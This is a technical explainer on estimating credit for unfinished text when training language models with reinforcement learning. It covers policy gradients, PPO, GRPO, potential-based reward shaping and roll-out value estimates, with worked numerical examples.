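# Estimating rewards for unfinished text in reinforcement learning of language models

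## Generating text as a series of decisions, and why unfinished text has no reward

Reinforcement learning scores the outcomes of a system's actions and updates the system to make better-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the update raises the probability of the high-scoring answers and lowers the probability of the others. Developers use this method to train chat assistants on human preferences and to train models to work through long problems in mathematics and code.

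The model nearly always receives a score only once, when the answer is complete, and answers have become very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts a solution to a grade-school word problem at about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A single right-or-wrong score then has to guide about 23,000 choices, most of which probably had nothing to do with the outcome. Researchers call dividing that score among the choices credit assignment. An obvious remedy is to score the text before it is finished. This sometimes helps a lot and often hardly at all, and understanding why requires a fairly exact picture of how training uses a score.

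### Prefixes, tokens and the freedom to go back

Text generation can be modeled as a Markov decision process, the usual formal framework for reinforcement learning. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formulation. The state $s_t$, or prefix, is the prompt plus the part of the answer the model has written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition only appends that token to the prefix, so all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), an episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. The finished answer is called a completion. The model, called the policy, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to each possible next token, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

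Text generation is an unusual environment for reinforcement learning because one can return to an earlier state. Anyone can give a language model half a solution and have it continue from there, even fifty times. A robot that has dropped a cup cannot return to the moment before and try a different grip, and Gym, a common software toolkit for reinforcement learning, only allows a restart from the beginning. Chess and Go also allow a return to earlier positions, and game-playing programs have used this heavily. An extra continuation sampled only to see how a prefix turns out is called a roll-out. Confusingly, many papers also use that word for the completions on which the model trains.

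Feeding text back into a model is not identical to resuming the interrupted computation, as Zhang points out, since the model's cached internal state and the state of the random sampler may differ, which can add noise to estimates of credit. This problem seems minor for a model that only writes, but it is serious for an agent that has already edited files or sent a message halfway through its task. A fair second attempt then needs a saved copy of the whole environment, because the transcript alone can't restore the files to their earlier state.

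### Why the reward waits for the end

Most rewards used today come from three sources. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a known one. For code, a test suite runs the finished program. For open-ended requests, developers usually train a preference model on human rankings of answers, then use it to score new answers.

None of these is much use for scoring unfinished text. Half a derivation contains no final answer to compare, and half a program usually won't run. A preference model can score a fragment, but its training data consists of human rankings of whole answers, and nothing in that data ties the score to how the fragment will end. The reward in the decision process is therefore zero at every token except the last, which receives the terminal reward $R$.

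Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that if only full answers have true rewards, we should drop the token-by-token picture and treat the whole answer as a single action, with the prompt as the only state. In their setting, the only quantity that exists for each token is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point but contains no information about whether the answer is good.

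Their argument about the reward is sound. An unfinished text has no reward, but it still has well-defined prospects, which can be better or worse.

### Value and advantage

The value of a prefix is the terminal reward one should expect if a given model continues from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t\right].$$

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a prefix is the probability that the model continuing it will reach a correct answer. This value depends on both the prefix and the model. A strong model may almost always correctly finish a half-written proof that a weak model would get wrong nine times in ten, so any claim about the value of a text has to specify which model is continuing it.

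The advantage of a token is how much it raises or lowers the value. In general it is the expected reward after taking that action minus the expected reward before. For text the transition is certain and the intermediate rewards are zero, so this reduces to a difference between neighbouring prefixes:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where a finished text counts as having a value equal to its reward. One can do the same for a whole reasoning step by subtracting the value at its start from the value at its end. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated these step advantages on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, most of them were at or near zero. Most steps of a typical solution leave its chances roughly where they were.

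### One number per token

Training climbs the gradient of the average terminal reward, $J(\theta)$. Its form follows from two facts. The gradient of a completion's probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result is the policy gradient, which for present purposes is best written with an unspecified multiplier $c_t$:

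$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The multiplier is the token's credit. Positive credit makes the token more likely in that context and negative credit makes it less likely, with larger magnitudes producing larger updates. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call it the gradient coefficient and use it to write many training methods in one notation. Much of the difference between the methods below is in what they use as this coefficient.

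The derivation gives $c_t = R$, so every token of a completion gets the completion's full reward. This is REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest of the methods. Its gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. For instance, with rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer produces no update, while a right answer raises the probability of every token in it, including filler.

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from the reward. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the token chosen. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the baseline's contribution to the gradient is therefore zero on average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this in one line. One baseline that takes little computation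 is the average of all rewards so far in training. A better one, which Ahmadian and colleagues favour under the name RLOO, is the average reward of the other completions for the same prompt. The value of the current prefix is better still in principle, because the credit then averages zero at every position.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, aims at that last option. It uses a critic, a second network that predicts the value of any prefix. The trainer fits the critic alongside the model, by penalising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. From the predictions $\hat V$ one computes the surprise at each token, $\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that token and the prediction after the last token counts as zero. The credit is a weighted sum of the surprises from that token onward:

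$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the sum includes only the immediate change in predicted value, which has little noise but carries all of the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum simplifies to $R - \hat V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

PPO also reuses each batch of completions for several updates, so it has to keep the model from moving too far from the version that generated them. The objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to remove the incentive to push it beyond a fixed range.

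According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, the critic for a model of 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes of extra memory, including the optimizer. The critic is also hard to train well when its only training signal is one reward at the end of the text. However, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* reports much better accuracy from critics that can also read other completions for the same prompt and their scores.

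GRPO, group relative policy optimization, does without a critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ completions, and the credit compares each with its group. In the notation of Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, completion $g$ has the advantage

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

with $\bar R$ the group's mean reward, $\operatorname{std}(R)$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two completions out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. In outcome-only GRPO, the form without any intermediate signal, $c_t = A_g$ for every token of the completion from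 first to last.

### A four-step solution

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in four steps and receives a reward of 1. Its chance of success, which is the value here, was 0.40 before the first step and 0.45, 0.20, 0.85 and 1.0 after the four steps. The first step helped slightly (+0.05), the second hurt (−0.25), the third more than made up for the loss (+0.65), and the fourth completed the solution (+0.15). These changes add up to 0.60, the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.40, because the values in between cancel.

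The table shows the credit each method assigns to each step, assuming that each step is one action, PPO has a perfect critic, and 40% of the completions in the GRPO group were correct.

| Credit given to | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | +1.22 | +1.22 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
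| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.60 | +0.55 | +0.80 | +0.15 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.65 | +0.15 |

GRPO reinforces the harmful second step exactly as much as the step that saved the answer. It also penalizes every good step in a solution that goes wrong only in its last line. In the fourth row, even a perfect critic gives the second step positive credit when used only as a baseline, because the lucky recovery in step 3 counts in step 2's favour.

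Uniform credit is wrong for some steps in this one completion, as Mishra and colleagues say in calling it a "credit assignment failure", but the errors average out over many completions. Of 100 completions that pass through the bad second step, twenty succeed and get +0.60 under REINFORCE with the 0.40 baseline, and eighty fail and get −0.40, for an average of −0.20. Completions that share only the first step average 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05. The bad step therefore averages 0.25 lower, which matches its advantage of −0.25. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how much weight each prompt gets but not this comparison.

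The main problem with crude credit assignment is noise. It still contains the correct signal, and finer credit assignment can at best extract that signal from fewer completions. How worthwhile that is depends on how noisy the crude version was and how much computation the finer one needs.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove a version of this for a single group. When several completions in a group begin with the same tokens, their combined update on those tokens is the same as if each had received the average reward of the completions that share them. In effect, GRPO estimates the value of the shared beginning from the group's own samples. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. Sullivan and Koller find that such overlaps are common in real training, but the effect stops where completions diverge. For the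 rest of each completion, GRPO can use only that completion's own reward, and the rest can be most of the text in a solution of thousands of tokens.

### Estimating, shaping and rewarding early

Papers on this subject often run together three things that do different jobs.

A roll-out estimate measures the value of unfinished text by sampling continuations. To estimate the value after the second step of the example, one feeds the first two steps back to the model, samples ten continuations and counts the correct ones. If two are correct, the estimate is 0.20. The estimate is noisy and requires generating extra text, and by itself it does not change the training. The method of Kazemnejad and colleagues uses these estimates in place of the critic's predictions but does not train on the roll-outs themselves. The goal is still only the terminal reward.

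Shaping adds a signal while keeping the goal. In its potential-based form, we choose any score $\Phi$ for prefixes, called the potential, set it to zero for finished texts, and add the change $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over a full completion, these additions cancel except for the starting term, which is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the ranking of finished answers cannot change. The potential can be a roll-out estimate, a critic's prediction or a crude rule of thumb. If it is the exact value, the shaped rewards in the example are +0.05, −0.25, +0.65 and +0.15, where the last is the terminal reward of 1 minus 0.85. This special case is probably why people confuse shaping with measuring value.

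A dense reward is any reward given before the end, and it carries no such guarantee. Suppose a trainer uses a process reward model, a learned model that scores each reasoning step, and gives 0.1 for every approved step plus 1 for a correct answer. A correct solution with four approved steps gets 1.4, while a rambling, wrong solution with twenty approved steps gets 2.0. Training will then favour rambling, even if the process reward model scores each step accurately.

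A dense signal is often added to the credit as an extra term. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on models that operate graphical interfaces, keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt and adds a standardized score for each step, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The weight can determine whether a harmful step is reinforced. In the four-step example, adding the plain change in value to GRPO's credit with a weight of 1 gives the harmful step 1.22 − 0.25 = +0.97, so the update still reinforces it, only slightly less than before. The step's credit does not become negative until the weight is nearly 5.

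## Theory: what reward shaping can and cannot change

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. Their first version rewarded progress towards the goal but didn't penalize riding away from it, and the agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem prompted by such failures, illustrates the problem with a short track. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the trainer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. One move forward and one back now earn 2 − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the trainer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

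Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem about potential-based shaping. In its general form, the trainer adds to the reward of each transition from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and vice versa, however bad the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse: unless one assumes more about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best.

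### The proof for text

Training on text usually does without discounting, so $\gamma = 1$, and the proof takes one line. Let $s_T$ be the finished text, with $\Phi(s_T) = 0$. The return from token $t$, meaning the sum of all rewards from there on, is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\left[r_k + \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = R - \Phi(s_t),$$

because the potentials in between cancel. At $t = 0$ every answer to a prompt loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

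A policy-gradient method can use $G_t$ as the credit for token $t$, since a token cannot affect earlier rewards. The term $\Phi(s_t)$ in the formula depends on the prefix and not on the token the model picks next, so it is a baseline. Shaping can therefore change the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. *RED* (2024), a paper on per-token rewards, states the equivalent result for advantages, which stay the same because the potential lowers the expected return by the same amount before and after the model picks a token.

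How much the noise changes depends on how well the potential predicts the outcome. Suppose the model succeeds from a given prefix 45% of the time. With a potential of 0, the average squared credit, a rough measure of noise, is 0.45. It falls to about 0.25 with a potential of 0.45, the true value, and rises to 2.65 with a potential of 2. The expected update is the same in all three cases, but estimating it equally well takes far more completions when the potential is 2.

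Some trainers credit every token with the total reward for the whole completion instead of the return from that token on. Each token's credit is then $R - \Phi(s_0)$, so the potential's values at later states have no effect. In outcome-only GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes $\Phi(s_0)$ as well.

When PPO uses a critic, the effect of shaping depends on what the critic has learned. If it has learned the shaped returns perfectly, it predicts $V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$, and the potential cancels out of every surprise $\delta_t$, so shaping changes nothing. If it is untrained and predicts zero everywhere, then at $\lambda = 0$ every token before the last gets the change in potential as its entire credit, and the model follows the potential even where it is misleading. Parr (2024) states the general result in the lecture slides *Shaping*, which is that adding a potential is equivalent to starting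 the value estimates at that potential. Shaping therefore gives the critic a better or worse starting point, which matters less as the critic improves.

### A reward for every translated word

In machine translation, BLEU is an unusually natural potential. This standard score measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, and a program can compute it for half a sentence as easily as for a whole one. In early experiments on training translation models, Bahdanau and colleagues rewarded each word with the BLEU score of the text up to and including that word, minus the score without it.

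Suppose a four-word translation has scores of 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.60 as it grows (these numbers are made up).

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the word | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reward for the word | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| Return from the word on | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Return with the final score only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

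The third row is the fourth row minus the first. This is potential-based shaping with the score of the prefix as the potential.

The third word gets positive credit despite its negative reward. If the model had chosen a different third word that raised the score to 0.40, and the translation had then ended at 0.50, that word would have earned +0.10 immediately but had a return of only 0.20, against 0.30 for the original. This difference of 0.10 equals the difference between the final scores. A method that sums the rewards to the end will therefore rank the original word higher, as it would with a single reward for the whole sentence.

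The prefix score is not an especially good baseline. It is always zero at the first word, so it reduces no noise there, whereas the average score of a few other translations would. Any large benefit from these word rewards would more plausibly come through the critic that Bahdanau and colleagues also trained, because the rewards give it something to learn from at every word.

### Rewarding the model with its own advantage

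A more ambitious idea is to reward each token by how much it improves the model's chances. Suppose that someone hands the trainer the exact values $V$ for the current model, and the trainer adds $\alpha$ times the advantage of each token to its reward. As in the four-step solution, the advantages along a completion add up to $R - V(s_0)$, so the completion's total is

$$R + \alpha\left(R - V(s_0)\right) = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha V(s_0).$$

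The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the expected gradient keeps its direction and is multiplied by $(1+\alpha)$. Adding the advantage directly to the token's credit gives the same result, because the advantage is a valid credit whose expected gradient is that of the terminal reward. In GRPO the identity holds for each prompt separately. Scaling the gradient this way has the same effect as raising the learning rate, and Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels the gradient's overall size.

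Adding the advantage can, however, reduce the noise relative to the average credit. In the four-step solution above, the harmful second step lowered the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.20. With a perfect baseline, completions that contain this step get a credit of +0.55 when they succeed and −0.45 when they fail. These credits average −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Adding the exact advantage with a weight of 1 lowers each credit by 0.25, so the average doubles to −0.50 while the standard deviation stays at 0.40. For this part of the noise, the improvement relative to the average is the same as from sampling four times as many completions.

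Exact values are not available in practice, and the roll-outs needed to estimate them may take more computation than the completions they save. But the identity suggests two explanations when someone reports a large gain from such a reward. Either the noise was a serious obstacle and the method reduced it with little computation, or the reward contained outside information, such as a person's judgment of a step or a stronger model's estimates.

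### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem takes a simple form for text. A prefix contains its own history, so only one path leads to it and no completion passes through it twice. For any extra token rewards, we can define $\Phi(s_t)$ as the total extra reward collected up to that point, which makes each extra reward a difference in $\Phi$. Every token reward is therefore already potential-based in form, and the theorem's only real constraint is that the extra rewards must add up to the same total for every finished answer to the prompt. Parr's intuition for the undiscounted case is that added rewards should cancel around any cycle. Text has no cycles, so every harmful bonus would pass that test.

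*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits Grześ (2017) with the requirement that all terminal states have a potential of zero when episodes are finite. The simplest way to violate this requirement is to forget to set the final potential to zero. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the potential is twice the score of a learned grader, which gives 0.9 to a fluent wrong answer and 0.2 to a terse correct one. If the trainer leaves these potentials in place at the end, the wrong answer gets a higher total (0 + 1.8 = 1.8) than the correct one (1 + 0.4 = 1.4). Subtracting the same starting potential from both doesn't change the order.

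*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which allows the potential to depend on the whole history, adds that the discount in the shaping term must match the discount in the return. In long texts, even a small mismatch can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Suppose the return has no discount and the shaping term uses $\gamma = 0.99$. The potentials no longer cancel, and each prefix along the way subtracts 1% of its potential from the return. Over 1,000 tokens with a potential of about 0.5, the total penalty is about 5, while a correct answer earns 1, so training would favour very short answers.

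Bonuses that the model can collect repeatedly cause the opposite problem. Parr describes a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never shoots. The rambling solution with twenty approved steps in the earlier example gains from its bonuses in the same way. Giving the bonus only once is safer, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is still not neutral, because an answer that contains the milestone now scores higher than an equally good answer without it. Subtracting all the collected bonuses when the answer ends restores the guarantee. The bonuses then serve only as a baseline and no longer increase the total reward.

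Even when the guarantee holds, it only preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, whether or not that reward is a good one. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) take a model trained to imitate demonstrations and use its log-probability for each token as a reward. They show that this reward equals an implicit task reward plus a change in potential, so both rewards have the same optimal policies. But log-probabilities are never positive, so further tokens can only lower the total, and maximizing it favours short answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that a half-trained version of the same model gives to the token.

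Sources disagree about whether the standard guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, citing Devlin and Kudenko (2012), reports that it does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on length predictions, advises keeping the potential fixed because the guarantee does not directly cover one that is updated along with the policy. For the policy gradient on text, the proof above covers most cases. If the trainer freezes the potential while scoring a batch, the shaping terms telescope within every completion, and the next batch has a different baseline. The proof does not cover a potential fitted to the same completions it then scores, because that potential depends on the tokens the model chose.

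Reward normalization, a common step in language-model training, can also break the guarantee. Some versions of GRPO standardize all step rewards within a group, then credit each step with the sum of the standardized rewards from that step on. Suppose a group contains the four-step solution, with shaped rewards of +0.05, −0.25, +0.65 and +0.15, and a correct two-step solution, with +0.45 and +0.15. Both sum to 0.60, as they should. The mean of the six step rewards is 0.20. Subtracting it from each reward changes the sums to −0.20 for the long solution and +0.20 for the short one, and dividing by the standard deviation makes these −0.70 and +0.70. The update now discourages the first step of the long solution and encourages the first step of the short one, only because the long one has more steps. If the mean were negative, the update would favor the long solution instead.

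A baseline normally has no effect on average because its contributions over all possible tokens cancel. PPO's clipping can prevent this by removing some of those contributions, depending on the sign of the credit. If a token has become 1.3 times as likely as when the model wrote it, and the clipping range ends at 1.2, clipping removes the gradient from a credit of +0.60. Subtracting a potential of 0.70 changes the credit to −0.10, and PPO then pushes the token's probability back down. In the first update on a batch, all probability ratios are 1, so clipping has no effect. The discrepancy grows with the number of updates per batch and is probably small when few tokens reach the limit.

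### Recovering step rewards from outcomes

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) determine whether step rewards contain anything that a learner could not work out from outcomes. They study offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of completions from some older policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards, then compare a learner that sees each step's reward with one that sees only the sum.

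Their method for the second learner is simple. Split the data in half. On the first half, search a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions for the one whose sums best fit the observed outcomes, by least squares. Use it to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and run any algorithm that expects step rewards. If the class contains the true reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted rewards $\hat r$ misjudge the expected total reward $J(\pi)$ of any policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

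$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of completions, $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ to reach some state and take some action there. Under this bound, the number of completions needed for a fixed error grows in proportion to $C$ and $H^3$. A learner with step rewards also needs data in proportion to $C$ in the worst case. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcomes are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to powers of $H$.

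It's surprising that this works, because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel in the sums. If $\hat r$ is 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for the next, the sums fit perfectly, but another policy might follow the overrated step with a different one, and then the errors might not cancel. The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. Many paths lead into and out of such a state, and the data contain various combinations of them. The sums can fit all these combinations only if the error is nearly the same on every path in, with the opposite error on every path out, so the errors also cancel for the new policy.

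In text, only one path leads to each prefix, so there is nothing to mix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO, a method that trains directly on preferences, that when tokens are actions, the last state contains the entire text and $C$ becomes a ratio between probabilities of whole texts. Even if the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely than the old one did, the ratio is about 21,000. The comparison between the two learners still holds, because poor coverage affects both, but neither bound guarantees much for ordinary text.

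Their second result bears more directly on current practice. Take any policy $\mu$, which need not be the one in training, and use its advantage as the step reward. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The left side is the total advantage that $\pi$ collects, and $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A policy $\pi$ that maximizes the total advantage therefore also maximizes the true reward, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy. If the advantages are estimated, the possible loss of true reward grows with the estimation error and the number of steps.

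Many methods instead reward each step with its Q-value, which is the value after that step. Jia and colleagues use a task with two successive choices to show that this can fail. The first choice gives no reward and leads to situation b or c. The second choice gives a reward of 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The policy $\mu$ goes to b and always makes the worse second choice.

| Route, with the better second choice | True reward | Sum of Q-values of $\mu$ | Sum of advantages of $\mu$ |
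|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-values favour c, so the learner loses a third of the achievable reward. They count the 1/2 that $\mu$ would get in c twice, once when the learner enters c and again as part of the 2/3. Advantages count only the improvement. The double counting is worse when solutions differ in length. The values after each step of the four-step solution sum to 2.50, while those of a two-step solution that reaches 0.9 and then 1.0 sum to 1.90.

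The identity for $A^\mu$ holds only if the learner sums the advantages to the end of the text. If the trainer credits each token only with its own immediate advantage under $\mu$, the terms do not telescope, and the expected update changes direction unless $\mu$ is the model itself. This is how a separate prover can help or harm training.

These results do not describe the speed of training. Jia and colleagues bound how much data is enough when the computer solves the fitting and optimization as well as the theorem requires. A policy-gradient method instead multiplies noisy credits by gradients, without performing that fit, and may need vastly more completions than the bound. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of step rewards probably reflects the limitations of algorithms. Their setting also defines step rewards as parts of the outcome, whereas a person who marks an error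 in line 3 of a proof may supply information that no number of right-or-wrong scores for the final answers would contain.

### Learning while collecting data

Reinforcement learning of language models is normally online, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. For this setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of episodes proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and to a coverage coefficient of the task. That is only about a factor of $H$ more episodes than a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. When transitions are deterministic, as in text, a simpler algorithm is enough. It fits a value function so that the differences in value along each completion add up to the observed outcome, which is the same telescoping sum as before.

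Fitting step rewards first and then treating them as correct, as in the offline method, can fail here. In a counterexample by Chen and colleagues, the first step always gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. Suppose a learner starts with the wrong hypothesis that the first step gives 0 and the second gives 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2. It prefers action 2 and observes the total it predicted, 0.39, every time, so it never tries action 1, which would have revealed the mistake. The loss is only 0.01, but further training never removes it.

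Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcome rewards can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. In their construction, the learner picks a direction $a$ in a space of $d$ dimensions and tries to match a hidden direction $v$. The first reward includes a term that grows steadily as $a$ gets closer to $v$, and the second includes the same term with a minus sign. The two terms cancel in the total, leaving a constant plus a small bonus for hitting $v$. A learner that sees both rewards needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while one that sees only the total has to guess and needs exponentially many in $d$.

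The cancelling hints are a potential-based shaping reward, with closeness to $v$ as the potential. They don't change the total reward for any choice, but they make an otherwise hopeless problem easy. This doesn't contradict the proof that shaping is a baseline, which only covers methods that sum the rewards following each action. Such a method would add the two hints together and lose the information, while an algorithm that processes each reward separately can use it. The example is artificial because its potential already encodes the secret.

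### When shaping reduces the samples needed

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that such outside knowledge helps in a less contrived setting. Their learner explores a task with finitely many states, starting with an estimate $\tilde V$ of the optimal value $V^*$. The estimate can be rough, as long as $V^* \le \beta\tilde V$ everywhere for some factor $\beta$. The learner uses a standard algorithm that gives a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, but scales the bonus with $\tilde V$ and caps its own value estimates at $\beta\tilde V$. It does not add $\tilde V$ to the reward.

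The cap lets the learner ignore parts of the task. If even the most optimistic value after an action is below what the best action offers, the learner soon stops taking that action and no longer visits states that can only be reached through it. Gupta and colleagues bound the reward lost during learning, and the main term of their bound depends on the number of remaining states rather than the total number. They tested this in small mazes, using estimates made by randomly distorting the true values. In a corridor where the learner starts in the middle and the goal lies to the left, it could ignore the right half and learned much faster than the standard algorithm. The gain was much smaller in a corridor with only one way to go. Very rough estimates slowed learning.

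The bound does not carry over to language models, because they do not explore by counting visits to states and the same long prefix almost never occurs twice. But the mechanism shows that a baseline cannot help the learner choose between tokens when all sampled answers to a hard problem fail. The shaped return is then $-\Phi(s_t)$ whichever token comes next, so it gives no information about which token would have been better. The learner needs a signal that shows which failed attempts got further than others.

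Grid-world experiments by Wang and colleagues show that shaping can help a lot, but that it is risky without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. A language model wrote bonuses for subgoals such as picking up a key, without trying to make them potential-based. In a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model revised its bonuses in response to short trial runs. In a simpler task, crossing a gap in a field of lava, success fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with the language model's first attempt at a reward.

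## Theory: estimating the value of unfinished text by roll-outs

The results above on rewarding a model with its own advantage assumed exact values, which nobody has. Roll-outs provide estimates instead. For one finished completion, the procedure is:

1. Choose cut points in the completion, for example at the end of each reasoning step.
2. Feed the text up to each cut back to the model and sample $K$ continuations to the end.
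3. Score each continuation with the usual terminal reward, and average the $K$ scores.
4. Give every token between two cuts the average at the later cut minus the average at the earlier one.

If $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ are the continuations from prefix $s$, the estimated value and the credit for the step from $s$ to $s'$ are

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s') - \hat V(s).$$

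Two of the values require no continuations. The value of the finished text is its reward, and the value at the start can be estimated from the rewards of the other completions already sampled for the same prompt.

Suppose that, in the same four-step solution with $K = 4$, 2, 1 and 3 of the four continuations succeed after the first, second and third steps, and that 40% of the other completions are correct. The estimated values are 0.40 at the start, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75 after those three steps, and 1 at the end, so the credits for the four steps are +0.10, −0.25, +0.50 and +0.25. They still add up to 0.60, so an overestimate at a cut only moves credit from the step after the cut to the step before it.

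### When the estimate is right on average

The estimate equals the true value on average if the continuations are independent samples from the model being trained, with the same sampling settings and length limit as its training completions. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the policy gradient is then unbiased for any number of continuations $K$, even $K = 1$. The estimate at the start of a step depends only on earlier text, so it can serve as a baseline without biasing the gradient. The estimate at the end of the step replaces the terminal reward and has the same average given the text so far.

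An error in the starting estimate therefore only adds noise, while a systematic error in the ending estimate can change the direction of training. Most estimates serve as the ending estimate for one step and the starting estimate for the next, so both kinds of error matter.

Length limits can easily introduce a systematic error. In the main setup of Singh and colleagues, 73% of the model's initial answers ran into a limit of 380 tokens. This causes no bias if the continuations have the same limit on total length, because the terminal reward also counts unfinished answers as wrong. But suppose a trainer stops continuations earlier to save computation. If the true value is 0.60 throughout and a third of the continuations from an early prefix are cut off and counted as wrong, the estimate there is only 0.40. Later prefixes need shorter continuations, so their estimates rise to 0.60, and the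 steps in between get a total of +0.20 even though the true value did not change.

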